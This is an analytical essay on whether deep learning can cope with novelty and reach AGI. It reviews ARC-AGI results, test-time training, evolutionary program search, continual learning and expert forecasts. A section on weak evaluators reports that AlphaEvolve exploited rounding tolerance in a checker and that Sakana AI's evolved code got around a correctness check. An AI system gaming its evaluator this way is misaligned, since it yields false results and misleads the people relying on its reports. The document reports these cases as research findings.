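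All these scores come from games that anyone can study in advance, so they are weaker evidence than scores on hidden games. A coding agent with broad access to its computer may even find information about a public game without playing it, so developers have to check for leaks.

### Training on the problem itself

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the problem it is currently trying to solve. An ARC-AGI puzzle with four solved examples offers little to train on, so the software makes more exercises. It hides the answer to one example and has the model predict it from the other three, then does the same with each of the others. It also rotates, reflects and recolors the grids. Four examples in eight orientations give 32 exercises, before any recoloring. Training then reduces

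L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, E₋ᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the grids before and after the change in example i, and E₋ᵢ contains the other examples. This is the usual loss, except that every exercise comes from one puzzle.

Updating all the weights for each puzzle would be slow, so the system in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) uses LoRA. LoRA replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables, and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B and A might have 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many as W. The system then compares candidate answers across several rotated and recolored versions of the puzzle and prefers those that score well in all of them.

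*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reports that models with test-time training were up to six times as accurate on ARC-AGI-1 as the same models without it. The best single model, with 8 billion weights, reached 53%, and a combination with program-writing systems reached 61.9%. This supports Chollet's view that fixed weights limited these models.

Some systems learn almost everything from the ARC puzzles themselves. Hu, Cy and colleagues (*ARC Is a Vision Problem*, 2026) trained an image-processing network only on ARC data, then adapted it to each new puzzle. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. They built in assumptions that suit pictures, for example that an object stays the same when it moves or changes size.

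ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, a system with no training set. It starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the examples that also produces an answer. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It couldn't have solved them by retrieving a similar puzzle, because the network had never seen one, although its designer chose a structure that suits grids. The score is low, but it shows that gradient descent can find a rule from a few examples. The limits that Chollet describes therefore apply to deep learning systems that do all their training in advance, not to gradient descent itself.

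### The ARC Prize 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize competition runs entries offline on hidden tasks, so they can't call a commercial system. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen, working with Simon Frieder, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal.

The open models available to competitors also improved as scores rose from 24% to 91%, so the rise does not measure what learning or search added. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks without any competition team's software. Contest hardware limits the size of the models teams can use, but a better starting model could still explain much of the improvement.

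Tufa Labs won the competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and Chen and Frieder came second with about 71%. Open systems can therefore adapt to many games their developers have never seen, though less efficiently than the scores near 100% on public games suggest.

Very small models also improved. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that took about four hours to train from scratch and evaluate. With two attempts per task, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Its training data included the solved examples from those tasks but not the answers it had to find, so it was trained on the test puzzles in much the same way as in test-time training. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved about 17% of the tasks, and a group of eight such models solved 22%. A model with 76 million weights in the 2026 competition scored 35.69% on the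 ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

These models were trained without language or any information about the world beyond colored grids. They show that a system can adapt to a new puzzle without vast knowledge, but their range is very narrow. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that narrowness would count against them, since nearly all their experience comes from one kind of task.

### Symbolic search without a network

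Case and Danger's program-search system, AlexNot, uses hand-written pattern-matchers in place of a neural network, so its results help show how much search can do alone. It evolves short programs, selecting for simplicity and accuracy in reproducing the examples. It solved 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) in the ARC-AGI-2 public set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

In 2025 that score would have been close to that of the third-placed entry in the competition, and AlexNot cost over 5,000 times less to run than NVARC. In 2026 it is far below the scores of the best networks. Search can therefore produce some adaptation without deep learning, but this evidence suggests that a learned guide helps a great deal. AlexNot also depends on human knowledge, because Case and Danger wrote its pattern-matchers themselves.

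The two methods solve partly different puzzles. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's network, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, but the two scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the true gain could be smaller.

### Evolutionary search with a language model

Evolutionary search changes programs and keeps the better ones, but random changes usually break a program. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new program, and the system stores it with its score.

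The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, on a grid with three positions in every direction. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. FunSearch found a set of 512, while the largest previously known set had 496.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs of several hundred lines. It needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Its developers tested it without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were worse, which shows that the gain came partly from building on earlier successes.

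ARC-AGI puzzles suit this method because software can test a candidate rule on the solved examples. In 2025, the model Grok 4 scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. Jeremy Berman used Grok 4 to evolve instructions in English and scored 29.4%. Eric Pang used it to evolve Python programs, saving useful ones in a library, and scored 26.0% at about an eighth of Berman's cost.

The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a similar loop and raised its score from 31% to 54%, according to ARC Prize. But the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. A fairer comparison would spend the same $31 per task on independent attempts and choose among them, to show how much of the gain came from revising candidates rather than from more computing.

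Such a comparison exists for TTT-Discover, a 2026 successor by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues. It combines evolutionary search with test-time training, updating the model's weights as attempts at a single problem succeed or fail. It improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. It also beat the same model given the same number of attempts with its weights frozen, so learning during the search helped.

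### When the evaluator is weak

Evolutionary search optimizes the evaluator's score, so it can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In 2025 Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Their checker allowed for tiny rounding errors, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners almost on top of one another, so that the checker counted different distances as equal.

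A longer search makes such failures more likely. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits a fault in the checker, a search that tries a million candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly find such an exploit, even though someone who reads ten candidates will almost certainly never see one.

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times from a system that evolved code for graphics processors. Users found that some of the code had exploited a flaw in the evaluation to avoid the check for correct results, and one user measured a slowdown. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its claims.

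Tao and colleagues could repair their checkers by using exact arithmetic or stricter rules. An evaluator is harder to repair when nobody can write down what a good answer looks like. Training a network to judge candidates might help, but this was Cognizant's original approach to ARC-AGI puzzles, and it worked less well than hoped. Cognizant's small transformer began as the part that generated candidates for that network to evaluate.

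### Keeping what works

Most of these systems lose what they learned once they finish a problem. Test-time training usually restores the original weights before the next puzzle, and the programs AlphaEvolve stores are used for only one problem.

Developers can save lessons outside the weights, as Pang did with his library. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. The agent scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the games it had played, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, then scored 96.42% using them. One model can therefore use lessons written by another, but Flash played the same games the manuals covered, so its score is little evidence of how well it would adapt to new ones.

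Saving lessons in the weights risks catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and retested it on older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% after training with LoRA. When they instead gave the model a large memory layer and updated only the entries that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text does, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

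Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation when both reach the same level on a new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to change the model's behavior less. In January 2026 they extended this idea to learning from worked examples. A model with an example in its prompt acts as the teacher for a copy of itself without the example. One model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

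A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, as Sutton describes. This is known as loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of photograph, then another two, and so on through 2,000 tasks. With one common setting, accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77%, about what a linear model achieves.

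Their remedy, continual backpropagation, estimates how useful each unit in the network is by updating a running average:

u ← ηu + (1 − η)|h| Σ|w|

Here u is the unit's usefulness, h is its output, the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections, and η is a number slightly below 1. Every so often, the software gives some of the least useful units new random weights. Networks with this change kept learning new tasks through the whole sequence. The method preserves a network's ability to learn but does not stop it from forgetting, so a system that learns over the long term would also need protection against forgetting. The networks were also far smaller than language models.

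There is less evidence about continual learning on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists an agent that carries its updated weights from one game to the next and scored 63.1% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in May 2026. The leaderboard includes no run of the same agent with fixed weights, so it is unknown how much the learning contributed to the score.

### Extensions or replacements?

The table compares these systems by the four functions of a novelty mechanism.

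| System | Noticing a misfit | Generating candidates | Evaluating them | Retaining what works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Wrong predictions | Language model writes the rules | Test against past moves | Program for the current game |
| Test-time training | No separate step | Adjusted weights | Fit to the examples | Usually nothing after the puzzle |
| AlexNot | Errors on the examples | Search guided by hand-written patterns | Accuracy and simplicity | No learned lessons between puzzles |
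| AlphaEvolve | People choose the problem | Language model edits programs | Scoring program that people supply | Best programs for that problem |
| TTT-Discover | People choose the problem | Language model that learns during the search | Scoring program that people supply | Weights and programs for that problem |
| Continual Harness | Review of its own play | Language model | Results in the game | Memories, skills and a revised prompt |
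| Continual backpropagation | No | New random units | Usefulness of each unit | Ability to learn, but not old skills |

Only AlexNot replaces deep learning, and neither Case nor Danger favors a return to purely symbolic methods. Test-time training and continual backpropagation change how a network learns. In Schema and AlphaEvolve, a network still writes the candidates, and ordinary software tests and stores them. Chollet's preferred remedy has the same structure, with a network guiding a search for programs, so the success of these systems supports both his proposal and deep learning.

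Since July, GPT-6 Astra has also built symbolic models of the games without a harness that prompted it to. A network can apparently learn to carry out much of the loop that Schema imposed from outside, but it still can't keep what it learned for the next game because its weights are frozen.

Benson-Tilsen would ask whether any of these systems can rework a concept. OPINE-World, which scored 78.4% on the public games, comes closer to this than most. It estimates how well its current types of object account for what happens in a game and explores to find where they fail. It can then rewrite the types along with the rules. But the games use ideas people have from early childhood, and the language model was trained on text about all of them, so OPINE-World may only be choosing a better concept from those it already has.

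## Whether general intelligence needs such a mechanism

A lasting weakness with novelty would prevent deep learning from leading to AGI only if general intelligence requires handling novelty well. Some people think it obviously does. Others think speed, low cost or very broad training could make up for the weakness. The answer also depends on how they define AGI.

### The argument that real work is full of novelty

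In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Bouchard argues that new situations come up constantly in real work, so a system that responds badly to them could not replace scientists, philosophers or journalists.

The companion post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, concerns what it means to have a skill. When we say that someone can play the strategy game StarCraft II, we assume they can adjust to an opponent who tries something strange, perhaps after losing a few games. A system with frozen weights that does well on a fixed test may lack this ability, so Bouchard does not count having many such skills as general intelligence.

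The companion post illustrates slow learning with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Even by this exaggerated estimate of human practice, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

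But AlphaStar learned one game almost from nothing, whereas people bring a lifetime of other experience to a new game. A model with broad training can adapt quickly afterwards, even if it learned slowly in training. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, although its training took far more data than a person ever sees. Keeping what it learns from the games is a separate problem, because its weights don't change while it plays.

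Some of Bouchard's other evidence is out of date. In late 2025 Bouchard wrote that LLMs had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which is no longer true after the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Bouchard also suggested ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as an easy way to tell an LLM from a person, but GPT-6.2 has since scored high on them. The argument that general intelligence requires being good at novelty doesn't depend on these examples, which concerned whether current systems are bad at it.

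### Self-driving cars

Bouchard's main practical example is driving, which is routine work and should be among the easiest jobs to automate. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* also discusses driving, noting that a teenager learns in less than 100 hours, while the cars of the driverless taxi company Waymo had logged millions of hours and were still progressing toward driving on highways and in snow.

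This comparison overstates the difference. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has spent them learning how objects and people move. Waymo's total also includes hours carrying passengers, which the cars would have driven even with nothing left to learn.

A reader replied to Bouchard that driverless cars were already far safer than human drivers. Bouchard objected that a parked car is perfectly safe too, and that companies restrict their cars to suitable areas and have people help them remotely. The reader accepted the point about restricted areas but cited crash data that Waymo had published in a journal. Bouchard thought this looked more rigorous than Waymo's earlier reports, but said safety is only one part of driving. Bouchard argued that companies would already be replacing drivers everywhere if the cars could do the whole job.

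Bouchard also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022 and said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". Karpathy suspected that Waymo relied on remote operators more than people realize. In the same interview he said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, so his suspicion is weak evidence.

Waymo began driving passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It still operates only in areas it has chosen.

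Driverless taxis show that AI can take over much of a job without handling everything that comes up. Suppose a car needs two minutes of a person's help in every ten hours of driving. One person could then support up to 300 cars, and the cars would do nearly all the work. But they would not be generally intelligent, even about driving, because a person would deal with the unfamiliar cases.

### Ways around the weakness

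Another reader argued that AI systems don't need to match people at everything, just as planes don't need to flap their wings, because their speed and low cost can make up for being worse at some things. The reader's example was a system that could read every clinical trial ever published and rank treatments by cost and benefit, which no doctor has time to do.

This works best where attempts take few resources and do no harm. AlphaStar could play for 60,000 years because a computer can run many copies of a game at once. A system could get that much practice at surgery or at negotiating mergers only if a simulation were good enough to replace the real thing.

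Developers could also train a system on so many kinds of task that little remains unfamiliar to it. Bouchard replies in a companion post that the data for many skills do not exist. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions because of privacy rules. Bouchard also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that another scale-up of reinforcement learning as large as the one so far would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The electricity needed would be lower if methods improve, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that hardware and software are both becoming more efficient.

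Jobs also change after a model's training ends. Retraining the model every few months can teach it about changes that people have already written about. The model would still need to adapt on its own to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, or to a problem that nobody has recorded.

Broader training might not help with invention at all. *From AGI to ASI* describes a possible "abstraction barrier", in which training on human concepts leaves a system unable to form new ones from raw data. The paper lists this as one way scaling could fail, but does not claim that the barrier exists. The idea is close to Benson-Tilsen's view that LLMs adopt concepts but cannot rework them.

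An AI system that is poor at invention might still help people build a better one. Bouchard objects, in another post, that people would first have to invent an AI system that can invent things. That is a good objection to the idea that such a system could improve itself without help, but researchers can supply the ideas and leave other work to the AI. If coding and running experiments take 80% of a research project's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. It can never go more than five times faster while people still do the other 20% at their old speed.

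*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, suggests closely watching how far AI automates AI research. According to the report, if AI substantially automated more than half of that research, people who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions.

One of Bouchard's critics agrees that LLMs will not become AGI but thinks another method could reach it quickly. In 2018 LLMs were the subject of a paper or two, and seven years later they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The critic therefore thinks a 50% chance is a reasonable starting guess that a new method could go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. Bouchard replies that roughly 40 years passed between the invention of backpropagation in 1970 and the breakthrough in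 image recognition in the early 2010s.

Both examples depend on where one starts and stops counting, so neither gives a reliable probability. The critic also pointed out that the right method may already exist in a paper that few people have read. If so, even a proof that today's deep learning cannot reach AGI would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### How the definition changes the answer

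*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. The table shows what would follow under five definitions if deep learning handles novelty badly.

| What the system must do | Would a weakness with novelty rule it out? | What survives of the claim |
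|---|---|---|
| Achieve goals in every environment a computer could simulate | Yes, but this standard rules out people too | Nothing specific to deep learning |
| Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | Yes, if the weakness is in adaptation | A system that adapts slowly or can't keep what it learns is not AGI |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Only if most such work involves a lot of novelty | Slow learners fail where data are scarce or mistakes are costly |
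| Match top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Probably, because research is an occupation | A weakness with invention could be enough to prevent AGI |
| Learn to exceed people at any human task, and learn other useful tasks | Yes, if the weakness is in adaptation | A slow learner fails, however many skills it has |

The second definition is ARC Prize's, and follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. It makes the ability to adapt necessary, so the only question left is whether deep learning systems have it. The best ones seem to have it in short games. We have much less evidence about skills that take a person months to learn, where frozen weights are a more serious handicap. This definition doesn't require great inventions, since most people who learn a trade never make one.

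The third definition, from OpenAI's charter, allows a system to be bad at novelty if most paid work is familiar enough, or if people handle the exceptions, provided the system still counts as highly autonomous.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter economic definition, the fourth in the table. It requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. An accounting system could therefore fail every unfamiliar task and still pass, if such tasks made up less than a tenth of the job. A system for scientists would probably fail if it could not produce new ideas, unless people counted that as a small part of a scientist's tasks.

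This definition also limits the cost of running the system to five times the cost of equivalent human labor, so a system can't make up for slow learning with unlimited computing. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 26 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid people per attempt. The definition applies to occupations rather than puzzle games, but a system with a similar cost ratio in an occupation would not meet it.

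Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would drop the term AGI because, they argue, people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. In their view, we notice the tasks evolution prepared us for and overlook the rest. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the last definition in the table, and measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

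Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected to LeCun's view that people are not general. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis's is about what a brain could learn in principle, without those limits.

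"Speed" in the proposed measure could mean hours or the amount of experience, and the difference matters for deep learning. A system that practices in thousands of simulations at once may learn a game within days, yet use more experience than a person could collect in many lifetimes. It would be a very slow learner by Chollet's standard, which is based on experience.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to come from several specialized systems rather than one. They favor networks that learn from unlabeled data and use abstract features, instead of words or pixels, to predict how the world will change. These networks still use deep learning, so LeCun's doubts about LLMs don't imply that deep learning cannot handle novelty.

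### What researchers expect

Bouchard and others often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The society published the results in March 2025 with a report by 24 researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

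Fewer people may have answered the question about scaling than took the survey as a whole. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer, and only 31% chose the one on AI systems with physical bodies. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% figure would be based on about 150 people, who may also have had stronger opinions than the other respondents.

Fortune (2025) treats the result as support for LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. This is fair, since LLMs are among the current approaches. But the question was about scaling, and a researcher who expects AGI to come from a new kind of neural network would also have answered "unlikely". The survey therefore doesn't show that most researchers think deep learning cannot lead to AGI. The report lists several things that current systems lack, including long-term planning, continual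 learning and a human-like memory for events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The respondents also answered before the results of 2026, and a later survey shows how quickly such opinions can become outdated. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low estimates thought such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current kinds of AI could not make.

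Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. It is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the low estimates, because the proof needed either fewer new concepts than those experts expected or a system that could help produce them.

The panel also underestimated AI on a difficult programming test. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

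In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel of experts about AGI under the strict economic definition. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. The experts answered before the Riemann proof and before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero.

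Definitions can change such forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. They add that definitions account for only part of the disagreement, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.
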